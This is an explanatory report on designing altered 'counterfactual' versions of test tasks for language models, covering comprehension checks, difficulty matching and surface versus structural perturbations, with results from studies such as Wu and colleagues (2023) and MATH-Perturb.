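# Designing fair altered versions of test tasks for language models: comprehension checks, matched difficulty and the kind of change made

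## What a counterfactual variant is meant to show, and what else can lower the score

A counterfactual variant is a familiar test task with one or more of its usual conditions changed. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9, where a column that reaches nine carries one to the left. The right column, 7 + 2, makes nine, which leaves 0 and carries 1, and the left column, 2 + 6 plus the carried 1, does the same. A person who knows how carrying works can do both sums, while a person who has only memorized that 27 + 62 is 89 can do only the first. Evaluators give altered tasks like this to large language models to find out how much a good score depends on a general method and how much on material from training.

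Ordinary test scores don't show whether a model can do a task in general. Language models learn from huge quantities of text scraped from the web, and test questions leak into that text, often with their answers. Writing new questions of the same kind, say 34 + 51 in place of 27 + 62, gets rid of exact copies but leaves the conditions of the task unchanged. A model could still answer every new sum with a routine that works only in base 10. Changing the base might reveal this, but adding more base-10 sums would not.

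Here, addition in base 10 is the default task, the version that most texts assume, and addition in base 9 is a counterfactual variant of it, or "variant" for short. A single question in either version is an item. Evaluators look at the default-counterfactual gap ("the gap"), the model's score on the default task minus its score on the variant. The word "counterfactual" is slightly too strong, because base 9 is a valid number system that differs only from the usual assumption.

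### A task and a world

Much of the current practice goes back to Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. They treat a task as a function $f_w$ that turns an input $x$ into an output $y$ under a "world" $w$, where the world is the set of conditions that hold while someone works out the answer. For addition the world includes the number base:

$$f_{\text{base 10}}(27+62)=89, \qquad f_{\text{base 9}}(27+62)=100.$$

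Writing new questions changes $x$ and keeps $w$. A counterfactual variant changes $w$.

The prompt, the text that goes into the model, has two parts to match. One part, $\text{prompt}_f(f,x)$, states the task and the item; the other, $\text{prompt}_w(w)$, states the world. The model's answer is the output with the highest probability given both:

$$h(f,w,x)=\arg\max_{y'} P_{\text{LM}}\big(y' \mid \text{prompt}_f(f,x),\ \text{prompt}_w(w)\big).$$

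In practice the software only approximates this maximum, since nobody can search all possible outputs. For the arithmetic items, the world part was a single clause stating the base to assume and its digits. The division is useful because an evaluator can put the same clause before a comprehension check, a much simpler question such as which number follows a given one, to see whether the model has understood the rule at all.

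If $A(w)$ is the share of items on which $h(f,w,x)$ equals the correct answer $f_w(x)$, the gap is $A(w^{\text{default}})-A(w^{\text{cf}})$, with "cf" for counterfactual. A model with a general procedure for addition should score about the same in both worlds, while a model whose procedure works only in base 10 should score lower in the counterfactual one. Wu and colleagues argue that an evaluator can attribute the gap to overfitting only if the task is similarly hard in both worlds. Overfitting here means learning that is so specific to the default conditions that it fails outside them.

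Any difference between the default task and the variant, other than familiarity, is a confound if it could itself produce the gap in scores. Extra difficulty is the most obvious one. Difficulty matching means making the two versions equally demanding for a solver who is equally familiar with both. Most people would find base 9 harder than base 10 simply for lack of practice, and difficulty matching should leave that difference in place, because the test is meant to measure the effect of familiarity.

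### Eleven tasks and four models of 2023

Wu and colleagues built eleven pairs of default task and variant. Besides two-digit addition in other bases, they asked models to predict a program's output and to write programs in "ThonPy", an invented version of the programming language Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0. Models also had to find the subject and verb in English sentences with scrambled word order, and to draw logical conclusions from premises that contradict common sense. Other variants rotated or swapped the compass directions in a room, or required code for an upside-down drawing. Two musical variants asked for chords on a guitar or ukulele with altered strings, and for the notes of well-known tunes in an unusual key. The last two variants swapped the starting positions of knights and bishops in chess, and reversed one rule of the card game SET.

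The four models tested were GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI, Claude 1.3 from Anthropic, and the second-largest version of Google's PaLM-2. On most tasks, each model answered once with a plain prompt and once with the added sentence "Let's think step by step", which makes a model write out its working before the answer. The table shows percent accuracy on three tasks with that sentence added, with the default score before the arrow and the variant score after it.

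| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 1.3 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition, base 10 → base 9 | 98.2 → 38.6 | 99.0 → 9.8 | 98.7 → 0.9 | 82.2 → 0.6 |
| Output of a program, Python → ThonPy | 73.5 → 24.8 | 54.0 → 10.6 | 36.3 → 6.2 | not run |
| Legality of a chess opening, usual set-up → knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 → 53.6 | 60.2 → 48.9 | 60.2 → 50.4 | 48.5 → 51.2 |

In the chess row, half of the openings are legal and half are not, so guessing would score about 50%. PaLM-2 did no better than that with the ordinary set-up, so its tiny negative gap is uninformative, because a default score has to be well above chance before it can fall. GPT-4's 53.6% with the altered set-up is also close to chance. Simply judging by the ordinary rules would not explain that score. Every opening in the test is legal in one set-up and illegal in the other, so a model that ignored the swap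 but otherwise judged as well as before would have scored about 12%.

The addition items have a similar safeguard. For base 9, the researchers kept only sums whose answer differs from the base-10 answer, so ignoring the base always produces an error. This introduces a small confound, because the two answers differ only if some column carries in base 9. Every base-9 item therefore involves a carry, whereas about a quarter of random two-digit sums in base 10 involve none. The confound hardly matters here, since GPT-4 got 98.2% of the base-10 sums right, including sums with carries, but it could have mattered a good deal if the default score had been lower.

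Prompting GPT-4 to work step by step raised its score on all three variants. The gap between its default and variant scores narrowed only in addition, from 76.6 points to 59.6. It grew from 39.8 points to 48.7 in the program task and from 23.8 to 34.2 in chess, because the default scores rose more than the variant scores. The gap can widen even when a model improves on the variant, which is a good reason to report both scores rather than only the difference.

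GPT-4's accuracy on addition fell from 98.2% with two-digit numbers to 83.4% with four-digit numbers in base 10, and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. Wu and colleagues attribute the smaller drop in base 10 to memorization. GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorized the answers at that length, since there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers. A well-practiced procedure for base 10 would better explain the figures, and it would also count as overfitting in their sense. Wu and colleagues place reasoning and reciting on a continuum, because most variant scores were above chance and models that did well on a default task mostly did well on its variant too.

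With sixteen worked examples in the prompt, each showing a sum in the relevant base column by column, GPT-4 reached 88.4% in base 9 and 99.9% in base 10. The examples reduced the gap from about 60 points to about 11, although the sums were no easier. So a large part of the original gap came from failing to find or follow the right procedure when the prompt only named the base, and a smaller part remained even with the procedure written out in the examples.

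### Later tests on newer models

All four models are long outdated, and their scores are from 2023. Later researchers have used parts of the suite, mostly the number-base tasks, with different items and measures.

The closest thing to a rerun is *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026), which gave sums such as 6 + 3 in base 7 to small "reasoning models", which produce a long stretch of working before they answer. By default, the models mostly did the sum without checking it. When the researchers forced the working to begin with a word such as "Okay", which tends to trigger re-checking, performance rose by up to 60%. A gap measured on the default behaviour would therefore have understated what the models could do.

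By 2025, simple puzzles about number bases were no longer an obstacle for newer models. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (Bhattacharya, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of small number puzzles that differ in a single feature, such as the base, which ranged from 4 to 19. GPT-4 and o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, solved them, but GPT-3.5 did not.

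On harder arithmetic, models still do worse in base 7 than in base 10. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight openly available reasoning models on addition and multiplication in both bases, using numbers of one to ten digits and 32 attempts at each problem. Every base-10 addition problem had at least one correct attempt, while an average of 40% of base-7 multiplication problems had none. These two figures differ in operation as well as base, so the difference between them is not a gap in the sense used here. But base-7 multiplication had the worst results of the four combinations, so the models did worse on it than on base-10 multiplication.

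In the same experiment, the smallest model got 8% of three-digit base-7 additions right at the first attempt and 98% within 32 attempts. This affects how to interpret any gap in scores, because a model that occasionally produces the right method can still score low on a single attempt. The usual accuracy figure does not distinguish such a model from one that never produces the right method.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, reused the arithmetic items of the 2023 study to test GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and other models. They split counterfactual reasoning into stages. In the first, a model reads the unaltered item and identifies its causal variables, including the "exposure", the condition whose effect is in question. GPT-5 scored 88.2 out of 100 at identifying the exposure in the arithmetic items, but this score does not measure how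 accurately it did the sums.

Researchers still draw this inference. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that the scores of two small models, trained with rewards for correct answers, fell from 74.8% to 41.2% and from 64.2% to 36.0% on questions whose rules contradict known facts. It concludes that such models recite what they know instead of applying the new premise. None of these works repeats the eleven tasks on frontier models, so the size of the gap on most of the suite today is unknown. The 2023 figures are therefore best quoted with their year and model.

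### Five other causes of a gap

Overfitting to the default is one explanation of a gap among several. The rivals are these.

- The model has not taken in the rule: GPT-3.5, working step by step, got 94.1% of very simple checks right in Python and 25.9% in ThonPy, so its low ThonPy score says little about its skill at tracing programs.
- The variant is a harder task: 27 + 62 has a longer answer in base 9 than in base 10, and Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, found that frontier models lose accuracy even at ordinary addition as the numbers get longer.
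- The variant brings a side demand, an ability it requires besides the one under test: to draw a house upside down without the programming language's own rotation command, a model has to recompute the position of every shape, whatever it knows about houses.
- The items are faulty: a LessWrong post on a rerun from March 2026, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, describes a large published drop on altered school mathematics questions that shrank drastically once the ambiguous items were out.
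- The gap is chance: when Wu and colleagues split GPT-4's results on melodies by the position of the note, each default score rested on eight tunes, and the gap came to 2.5 points at the fifth note and 36.2 at the sixth.

Several of these factors can operate at once, and how plausible each one is depends on the result. Chance cannot explain the base-9 result, which rests on 1,000 sums, and faulty items are unlikely because a computer can work out the correct answer to each sum. Misunderstanding the rule is a poor explanation for GPT-4, which answered 90% of the comprehension checks for base 9 correctly, but a better one for Claude 1.3, which answered 47.5% correctly. Difficulty is harder to rule out, and Wu and colleagues concede that an objective measure of it may not exist.

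They partly answer this worry by pointing to the size of the gaps, since a fall from near-perfect to near-zero scores suggests overfitting even where the comprehension check went badly. This is a reasonable way to judge whether there is any overfitting, but not how much. It also doesn't work for a gap of five or ten points, which a modest confound could produce by itself.

### When a variant hides memorization

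A model can also do well on a variant while still depending on the default, so the gap between its two scores understates that dependence. This error gets less attention than the opposite one.

A model can solve a variant by converting it back to the familiar task. To add 27 + 62 in base 9, for example, it can convert the numbers to 25 and 56 in base 10, add them to get 81, and convert 81 to 100 in base 9. The answer is right, but the model added only in base 10. Wu and colleagues count a new number base among the changes that require a real grasp of the altered world, and the conversion does take some knowledge of base 9. Whether this method should count as success depends on the claim being tested, because it is good evidence that the model can use the rule but poor evidence that its procedure for addition is general.

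They themselves worried about the logic task. Suppose a model has memorized an intricate argument about dogs, and the variant replaces "dogs" with "headphones" so that the premises become absurd. The model can swap the word back and recall the old conclusion without following the argument. They found no good way to forbid this, and they suspect it helps explain the generally high scores on that variant (82.7% for GPT-4, against 98.8% on the default). In the drawing task they could forbid the shortcut by banning commands such as "rotate", but the ban creates the side demand in the list above, which is another source of error.

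Mapping back can also lower the score. Many musicians who need a tune in an unfamiliar key first recall it in the usual key and then shift each note. A model that works like this has to get two steps right instead of the default task's one, and its lower score may come from the extra step. The researchers reply that relying on the extra step may itself be a sign of overfitting to the usual key. That is a fair point, but we can't tell from the score alone whether a model worked this way.

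Memorization can also be hidden if the model is already familiar with the variant. Wu and colleagues required only that their variants be less common than the default in the training text, not absent from it, and they acknowledge that the gap might be larger under conditions a model had never seen. Their compass task shows how hard it can be to judge which version is less common. Its default follows the convention of image-processing software, in which the vertical axis points down and north is (0, −1). Swapping north and south makes the axis point up, as it does in school graphs. With step-by-step prompting, PaLM-2 scored 84% on the default and 95% on this variant.

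The danger has grown since 2023 because developers now train models on puzzles as well as web text. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) lists conversion between number bases among the tasks selected for reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards correct answers. A model that has practised such conversions might add almost as well in base 9 as in base 10, and the small gap would reveal little about how well it would handle a rule it had not practised.

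## Choosing what to change: surface and structural perturbations

The kind of change the designer makes strongly affects what a score gap between the original and altered task can mean. A surface perturbation changes names, wording, symbols or numbers but keeps the solution steps the same. A structural perturbation changes a rule, a constraint or the question itself, so that the same inputs lead to different answers or the usual method stops working. Either kind may alter only a word or two.

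### New numbers, a new rule or a broken method

Replacing 27 + 62 with 34 + 51 is a surface perturbation. A model that has only stored the answer to the original sum should fail, while a model with a working method for base-10 addition should do as well as before, whether or not that method generalizes. A steady score rules out recall of particular answers but little else. If the new numbers are no harder, a drop suggests such recall. GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics questions with exchangeable names and numbers, is the best-known test of this kind.

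Adding 27 and 62 in base 9 is a structural perturbation that keeps the general procedure for addition. A model that recites the familiar answer should give 89, while one that reasons should give 100. A drop in accuracy can reveal that a model's procedure is tied to base 10, which changing only the numbers can't reveal, but a misunderstood rule or the extra work could also cause the drop. *MatheMagic* (2025) applies the same idea to high school mathematics by changing the rules of arithmetic, so that most of what a model learned in training is wrong. Some of its new rules, especially those that require several steps, proved far harder than others, so two tests that both change a rule may differ greatly in difficulty.

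A small edit can also make the old method fail. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) alters a competition problem in which three of ten people sitting at a round table are picked at random to give a presentation. The original asks for the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to pick three people and 10 of them are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. The altered version puts the three presenters in a specific order and asks for the probability that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must now sit in the middle, which happens in 20 of the 720 ordered choices, so the answer becomes 1/36.

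A model that is reciting should count as before and answer 1/12, while one that is reasoning should notice that the order matters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the altered problem right in half of 20 attempts, and 30% of its mistakes came from treating the new condition as the old one. Its other mistakes had other causes. The weakness of this design is that the new method may be harder than the old one, so a model can fail without reciting. Its strength is that the designer can work out in advance which wrong answer the old method would give, then count how often it appears.

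### How two earlier tests drew the line

In *DS-1000*, Lai, Li and colleagues (2022) classified edits by whether they changed the reference solution (the testers' own correct program), which is an easy criterion to apply. They hand-edited 20 exercises on NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, from a collection whose solutions people have copied several thousand times on the code-sharing site GitHub. A surface edit, such as rewording a request for a 5-by-5 matrix, left the reference solution unchanged. A semantic edit, such as asking for the minimum instead of the maximum, changed it but not, in the annotators' judgement, its difficulty.

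Codex-002, an OpenAI model for writing code, scored 72.5% on the original exercises, 50.8% after surface edits and 23.6% after semantic ones. In 36% of cases it still gave the original answer after a semantic edit. This is the most informative figure, because extra difficulty would explain a wrong program but not why the model repeated the original answer. The sample was only twenty exercises and the model is long obsolete, so the study is now useful mainly for its method. Even switching from maximum to minimum took work, since the annotators had to change every mention of the word, the surrounding code, the reference solution and the automatic scoring.

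In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) define a "local perturbation" as a minimal change to a puzzle that keeps both the principle needed to solve it and its approximate difficulty. They worked with Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which. Suppose Ann says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "Ann and I are of the same type". Ann's claim means that the two must differ, so Ben is lying and Ann is the knight. If Ben says "different types" instead, he is telling the truth, so he is the knight and Ann is the knave.

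Xie and colleagues' software made six altered versions of each puzzle. Two were "problem-level" edits, like the one to Ben's claim. These replaced either a whole statement or one part of it, and always changed the solution. The other four were "language-level" edits: uncommon names for the people, other names for the two roles, a new order of statements, and a role flip, in which knights lie and knaves tell the truth.

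To summarise the results, they defined a memorization score,

$$\text{LiMem} = \text{Acc}\cdot(1-\text{CR}),$$

where Acc is the share of puzzles a model solves and CR is the share of those that it still solves after the edit. A model that solves 90 puzzles out of 100, and 60 of those 90 in their edited form, scores 0.9 × (1 − 60/90) = 0.3.

An erratic solver also gets a positive score. If a model solves every puzzle, edited or not, with the same probability $p$, its expected score is $p(1-p)$, which can reach 0.25 without any memorization. Xie and colleagues trained models on the puzzles and found scores of about 0.5 on eight-person training puzzles, too high for erratic solving alone. Problem-level edits generally produced higher scores than language-level ones, so the models solved reworded puzzles more reliably than puzzles with changed logic. Training also improved their performance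 on unseen puzzles, which suggests that memorization and reasoning increased together.

The role flip was the exception among the language-level edits. Accuracy on flipped puzzles was close to zero, and Llama3-8B's memorization score was about 0.8. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models' answers still followed the everyday idea of knights as honest instead of the new definition. Although the edit changes only a few words, it is a structural perturbation by the definition used here, because anyone who reads "knight" in the usual way gets the puzzle wrong. It therefore needs a comprehension check, just as base 9 does.

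### Simple and hard edits in MATH-Perturb

Huang and colleagues compared both kinds of edit using problems from the hardest of the five levels in MATH, a widely used collection of problems from American high school competitions. Twelve doctoral students with strong mathematical backgrounds wrote two new versions of each problem. The "simple" version had to be solvable by the same method as the original, and in most cases only the numbers changed. For the "hard" version, they had to change the problem so that the original method no longer worked, for example by raising the degree of a polynomial, removing a symmetry that the original solution relied on, or making a number so large that trying every case was no longer practical.

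Both versions had to stay close to the original text but have a different answer. The annotators checked their own work, and a second annotator checked each answer independently. The researchers then reviewed every problem on which OpenAI's o1-mini's answer differed from the official one, and confirmed the official answer. After these checks, 279 pairs remained. The edits were small enough that when the researchers used each altered problem, hard or simple, as a search query among the 279 originals, the right original almost always came first.

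The table gives percent accuracy for five of the 18 models tested, all from 2024. The models worked without tools, because short search programs could have solved many of the problems by brute force.

| Model | Original | Simple | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
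| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

The paper's abstract reports a 16.5-point drop for o1-mini from the simple versions to the hard ones. Measured from the originals, the drop is 15.8 points. The baseline matters a little more for Gemini, which drops 12.9 points from the simple versions and 14.3 from the originals.

The simple versions show how a surface perturbation can help detect stored answers. Huang and colleagues drew problems from both parts of MATH: the training part, which developers may use to train models, and the test part, which they should not. MetaMath-13B, a small model specialised in mathematics, scored 32.3% on original problems from the training part and 7.3% on their simple versions. On problems from the test part, it scored 5.2% on the originals and 7.8% on the simple versions. Because its score fell only on the training problems, the drop is good evidence that the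 model had stored them. o1-mini's score did not fall notably on either part, so its results on the simple versions give no sign of stored answers.

### Reuse of the old method, or a harder problem?

Results on the hard versions are more difficult to interpret. The annotators' instructions called for problems that need deeper understanding and harder techniques, so even a solver that had memorized nothing would probably do worse on them. Huang and colleagues knew this and looked for traces of the old method in three ways.

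They began by reading wrong solutions. o1-mini failed the hard version of 56 problems that it had solved in the original or simple version. After inspecting 20 errors by hand, they estimated that memorization caused 40% of such failures for o1-mini and 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For o1-mini, that would be about 22 of the 56 problems, or 8 percentage points of accuracy. But with only 20 cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 61%, so memorization could account for between 4 and 12 points.

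It is also hard to say what counts as memorization in a single solution. A student who has never seen the original problem might sensibly try the standard technique first and fail to notice that it doesn't apply. Some errors point to memorization more clearly. One original problem asked for all integers that satisfy an equation, and its hard version changed the equation and asked for only the smallest. o1-mini solved the new equation correctly but then listed both solutions, 10 and 13, as if answering the original question. It made this mistake in 5 of 20 attempts and made no other mistakes.

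Counting the errors that repeat the original answer needs no such judgement. On the hard versions, 9 of o1-mini's 60 errors and 13 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 171 repeated it. If o1-mini had got all nine right, its score would have risen by about 3 points and most of the gap would have remained. But this count misses much of the reuse, because the old method applied to new numbers usually produces a new wrong answer. Computing the old method's answer to each altered problem and counting the errors that match it would have been more informative.

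Huang and colleagues also showed the models the original problem with its solution before asking the hard version. For o1-mini, 24 wrong answers became right and 24 right answers became wrong, so its score did not change. The researchers attribute the newly wrong answers to a misleading effect of the original solution. But these models' answers vary between attempts, so some would have flipped if the researchers had asked the same question twice, and equal numbers in both directions are what chance would produce. The original solution helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet much more than it misled it, raising its score from 38.7% to 49.5%, compared with 40.9% when the model saw a random example from the same subject.

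*MATH-Perturb* shows from individual errors that strong models of 2024 sometimes reused a method that no longer applied, but it doesn't show how much of a 15-point gap came from doing so.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, tried to automate the search for reuse of original solutions. They altered competition problems and puzzles so that solving them takes different steps, and used a numerical measure of text similarity to compare each paragraph of a model's working with the original and new solutions. Their "contamination ratio" is the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution. Accuracy held up until the ratio reached about 40% and fell sharply beyond that. This suggests that reuse lowers accuracy, but some of the relationship comes from how the ratio is calculated, because a failed attempt will tend to look less like the new solution whatever caused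 the failure. The ratio also counts a paragraph as contaminated when it tries the old method in order to reject it.

A neater solution is to make the altered problem easier. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) took 97 well-known puzzles and edited them slightly so that the answer became obvious. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The task is to decide whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, because each meeting lowers two counts by one and raises the third by two, so the three counts always leave different remainders when divided by 3. A single colour would require two counts of zero, which have the same remainder. The edit changes 13 to 15, so the purple and yellow chameleons can pair off, leaving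 every chameleon maroon.

Models that did well on the famous puzzles tended to fail on the trivial versions, often because they repeated steps from the harder solution. Extra difficulty can't explain the drop. To check that the models could handle the easy logic, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the trivial puzzles in a new setting, replacing the chameleons with football fans who change teams. Every model did better on these than on the versions that resembled the famous puzzle, so the resemblance was lowering the score.

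A model may also fail a famous puzzle with one number changed because it suspects a misprint and answers the question the writer seems to have meant. In a test by Jang and colleagues, a model was told that a puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, a classic about moving discs between pegs, and it openly treated the statement as a typing error. Adding a sentence that confirms the text is correct as written would make this interpretation less likely. Newer models still make mistakes on such altered puzzles. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 98.8% on riddles with a trick and 30.1% on altered riddles without one.

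### Radicals and incidentals

Psychologists who generate test items for people call a feature of an item a "radical" if it affects how hard the item is, and an "incidental" if it doesn't. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* (2025), a review of the field, credits both terms to Irvine (2002). Items that differ only in incidentals are "isomorphs", which should be interchangeable in a test.

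Radicals affect a task's difficulty and incidentals don't, but either can be a surface or a structural change. Changing the numbers in a sum is a surface change, but it acts as a radical if the new sum requires carrying and the old one didn't. Asking for the minimum instead of the maximum is a structural change, but probably an incidental one. Matching difficulty means making the structural change an incidental for a solver equally familiar with both rules.

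Whether a feature is a radical also depends on who is solving the item. Sonnleitner, Bernard and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Cognitive Item Models for Fair and Theory-Grounded Automatic Item Generation*, tested 612 generated mathematics items on schoolchildren in Luxembourg. Experts had chosen the pictures and settings as incidentals, but in items on numbers and operations, the setting changed the difficulty in six of seven templates in grade 1, seven of eight in grade 3 and only two of eight in grade 5. Carrying in addition made items harder in grade 3 but had no significant effect in grade 5. The choice of numbers seems to matter even less for older students. Chen, Zilles and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of discrete and continuous parameter variation on difficulty*, analysed over 300 question templates from university courses and found that in most cases the values filled in made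 no significant difference to difficulty.

A model with a well-practised base-10 routine may resemble the fifth-graders in base 10 and the third-graders in base 9. Carrying would then add no difficulty in the default task but some in the variant. The test is meant to detect this familiarity effect, but the effect also means that a feature harmless in the default task can't be assumed harmless in the variant.

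Experts can't always predict how difficult a task will be. According to the review, correlations between the difficulty experts predict and what test-takers experience range from 0.10 or less to 0.80. Huang and colleagues found a similar problem on a small scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the hard versions of 20 tasks but failed both the original and simple versions. They attribute these cases to a mismatch between the annotators' idea of difficulty and the models' abilities.

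Rewording deserves the same suspicion. In *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026), AI agents repeatedly rewrote standard computer science problems to make them harder. Across twelve models, mean accuracy fell from 86.0% to 56.4% on problems with known fast methods, and from 61.4% to 41.9% on a class with no known fast method. Accuracy fell more on the easier class, and some of the largest drops were on famous problems that models had solved almost perfectly in their textbook wording. Familiarity with that wording probably explains part of the drop. But recognising a well-known problem in disguise is extra work for anyone, and the rewriting was meant to cause failures, so the size of the drop doesn't measure memorization.

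The review also reports that people score higher when they retake a test, and that the gain is often nearly as large when the new items differ only in surface features as when they are identical. The leading explanation is that test-takers remember and refine their strategies for a type of item. These strategies still work for people, and presumably for models, when only names and numbers change, so a surface perturbation can't show whether a strategy is general or narrow but well practised.

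### The route back to the default

Some changes are easy to undo, like the swap of "dogs" for "headphones" in the logic task of Wu and colleagues, and a model that undoes them can answer from memory. They had no way to forbid this in the logic task, and in the drawing task they banned commands such as "rotate" only through an instruction in the prompt.

A ban in the prompt is weak unless someone enforces it. About a fifth of Lai and colleagues' programming exercises come with an automatic check that rejects a program if it uses a forbidden command or lacks a required one. The same check would work for code that draws pictures, but not for the logic task, because a model can swap two words back without leaving any trace in its answer.

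ThonPy, the one-based Python of the program task, has no equally simple route back to Python. Replacing every `[i]` with `[i-1]` correctly turns `letters[1]`, the first entry of a list in ThonPy, into Python's `letters[0]`. But Wu and colleagues point out that this replacement fails for dictionaries, which store each value under a label. If `price` is a dictionary, `price[3]` means the value stored under the label 3 in both languages. Subtracting one would fetch the value under the label 2, or produce an error if there is none. A solver therefore has to know which brackets belong to lists and which to dictionaries, and that can require following the program. A careful model can still translate each case correctly.

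Designers can also use freshly generated items to stop a model from retrieving the answer. Translating an argument about headphones into one about dogs helps the model only if it has seen the dog argument before. If a generator has just produced the argument, as Xie and colleagues' software does for knights-and-knaves puzzles, the translated version is new too, and the model still has to reason it through. Even with fresh items, a model can use a procedure that works only in the default world, such as converting a base-9 sum to base 10 and adding there.

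Some perturbations test whether a model can recover the default problem from an altered version. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) scrambles the text of mathematics problems and tells the model how to unscramble it, so the model must restore the default problem before solving it. The paper calls the resulting weakness "structural", but this report treats the change as a surface perturbation because it alters only the presentation of the mathematics. Having to decode the text also adds a heavy side demand. A drop in performance therefore shows trouble with decoding and solving together, and is weak evidence about whether the model had memorized the problem.

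The choice of change follows from the claim that the evaluator wants to test:

| Claim to be tested | Change to make | What to look at besides the gap |
|---|---|---|
| The model recalls answers to published questions | New numbers, same steps | Whether the drop is confined to questions that were available for training |
| The model depends on familiar wording | New wording, same solution | Whether the new wording is as clear as the old |
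| The model's procedure works only under the usual conditions | A new rule with the same general procedure, such as base 9 | A comprehension check, and how often answers fit the old rule |
| The model applies a familiar method without checking that it fits | A small edit that defeats the method and makes the problem easier | How often the old method's answer appears, and the score on the same logic in a new setting |
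| The model can follow a stated rule by any route | A new rule, with translation back allowed | Final answers on fresh items |
| The model can work under the new rule without translating back | A new rule that no simple substitution undoes, on fresh items | Automatic checks for forbidden shortcuts, where the answer would reveal them |

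## Writing a comprehension check and reading its result

A model that answers 89 to 27 + 62 in base 9 may be unable to add in base 9, or it may have ignored the words "base 9" and added correctly in base 10. The answer alone doesn't show which happened, so Wu and colleagues gave each variant its own comprehension check.

Formally, the check is a control task $g_w$ with its own input $x'$ and output $y'$. It has to be simpler than the main task $f_w$, and its answer has to differ between the two worlds:

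$$g_{w^{\text{cf}}}(x') \neq g_{w^{\text{default}}}(x').$$

The evaluator puts the same statement of the altered rule, $\text{prompt}_w(w^{\text{cf}})$, before both the check and the main task. A model that usually passes the check has understood that statement well enough to apply it at least once. There is no formula for how much simpler the check, $g_w$, should be than the main task, and Wu and colleagues relied on intuition.

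### What a good check requires

The comprehension check and the test task should state the rule in the same words, because an explanation of carrying that appears only in the check would help only with the check. For base 9, Wu and colleagues used the same clause about the base and its digits in both prompts. But they also told the model to answer the check by counting through the few preceding numbers, and they gave no such hint with the sums. A model that passes can therefore count in base 9 when told to, but it may still add in base 10.

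A comprehension check must use a question whose answer differs between the original and altered versions of the task. For example, asking what follows 18 works because the answer is 20 in base 9 and 19 in base 10, but asking what follows 14 doesn't because the answer is 15 in both. In slides about the study, Wu and colleagues use the example of 78, which is followed by 80 in base 9 and 79 in base 10. In the test itself, only 100 of the 200 questions for base 9 were about numbers ending in 8. The other 100 were about numbers ending in 0, to see whether the model knew when not to carry, and their answers are the same in both bases.

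A model that ignored the base would therefore score 50% on the check and 0% on the sums. Claude 1.3 scored 47.5% on the check and PaLM-2 scored 53.5%, so neither score is evidence that the model understood the rule. GPT-4's 90% means that it got at least 80% of the useful half right, and GPT-3.5's 77% means at least 54%. Separate scores for the two halves would have given the exact figures. Numbers ending in 7 would also have been better controls than numbers ending in 0. For example, 17 is followed by 18 in base 9 but by 20 in base 8, so a wrong answer would reveal a model that was using base 8 by mistake.

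The same weakness is worse in the check for guitars with altered tuning. The model has to give 18 answers, naming the notes on all six strings at three positions. When the variant retunes one string, only three of the 18 differ from those for an ordinary guitar, so a model that ignored the retuning would score 83%.

The check should also need as little as possible besides the rule. The best way to find out is to ask the same question in the default world. All four models answered every successor question correctly in base 10, so the question form caused them no trouble, and their errors in base 9 came from the base. (A similar question, about which letter comes next, suits a shuffled alphabet.)

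A comprehension check needs many items, because a model that sometimes makes mistakes can still get a perfect score on a short check. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4 got all 18 guitar answers right for every tuning, but a model with a true success rate of 85% would also get 18 out of 18 about one time in 20. Asking the same question again doesn't add items. The chess check covers only eight pieces, so Wu and colleagues collected 15 answers for each, at a setting that makes answers vary very little. Those 120 answers show whether the model is consistent about eight facts.

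Finally, the designer has to choose whether to ask the check questions separately or in the same prompt as the task. A separate check can't influence the model's work on the task, but it doesn't show that the model understood the rule while working on any particular item. A check in the same prompt does show this, but it lengthens the prompt and may serve as a reminder of the rule. If the variant's prompt includes the check, the default prompt should too, as in the program and drawing tasks, so that the check adds the same amount of work to both.

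### Five checks from the 2023 suite

The table gives GPT-4's percent accuracy with step-by-step prompting. In every row it did far better on the check than on the variant.

| Variant | What the check asks for | Check | Default → variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python with lists counted from 1 | Output of one-line commands | 90.9 | 73.5 → 24.8 |
| Chess with knights and bishops swapped | Starting squares of these pieces | 100 | 87.8 → 53.6 |
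| SET with one rule reversed | Whether three cards form a valid set | 96 | 100 → 61 |
| Drawing an object upside down | A line at the top of the picture, also flipped | 99 | 86 → 51 |
| Compass directions rotated by 180 degrees | The coordinates of each direction | 100 | 98 → 9 |

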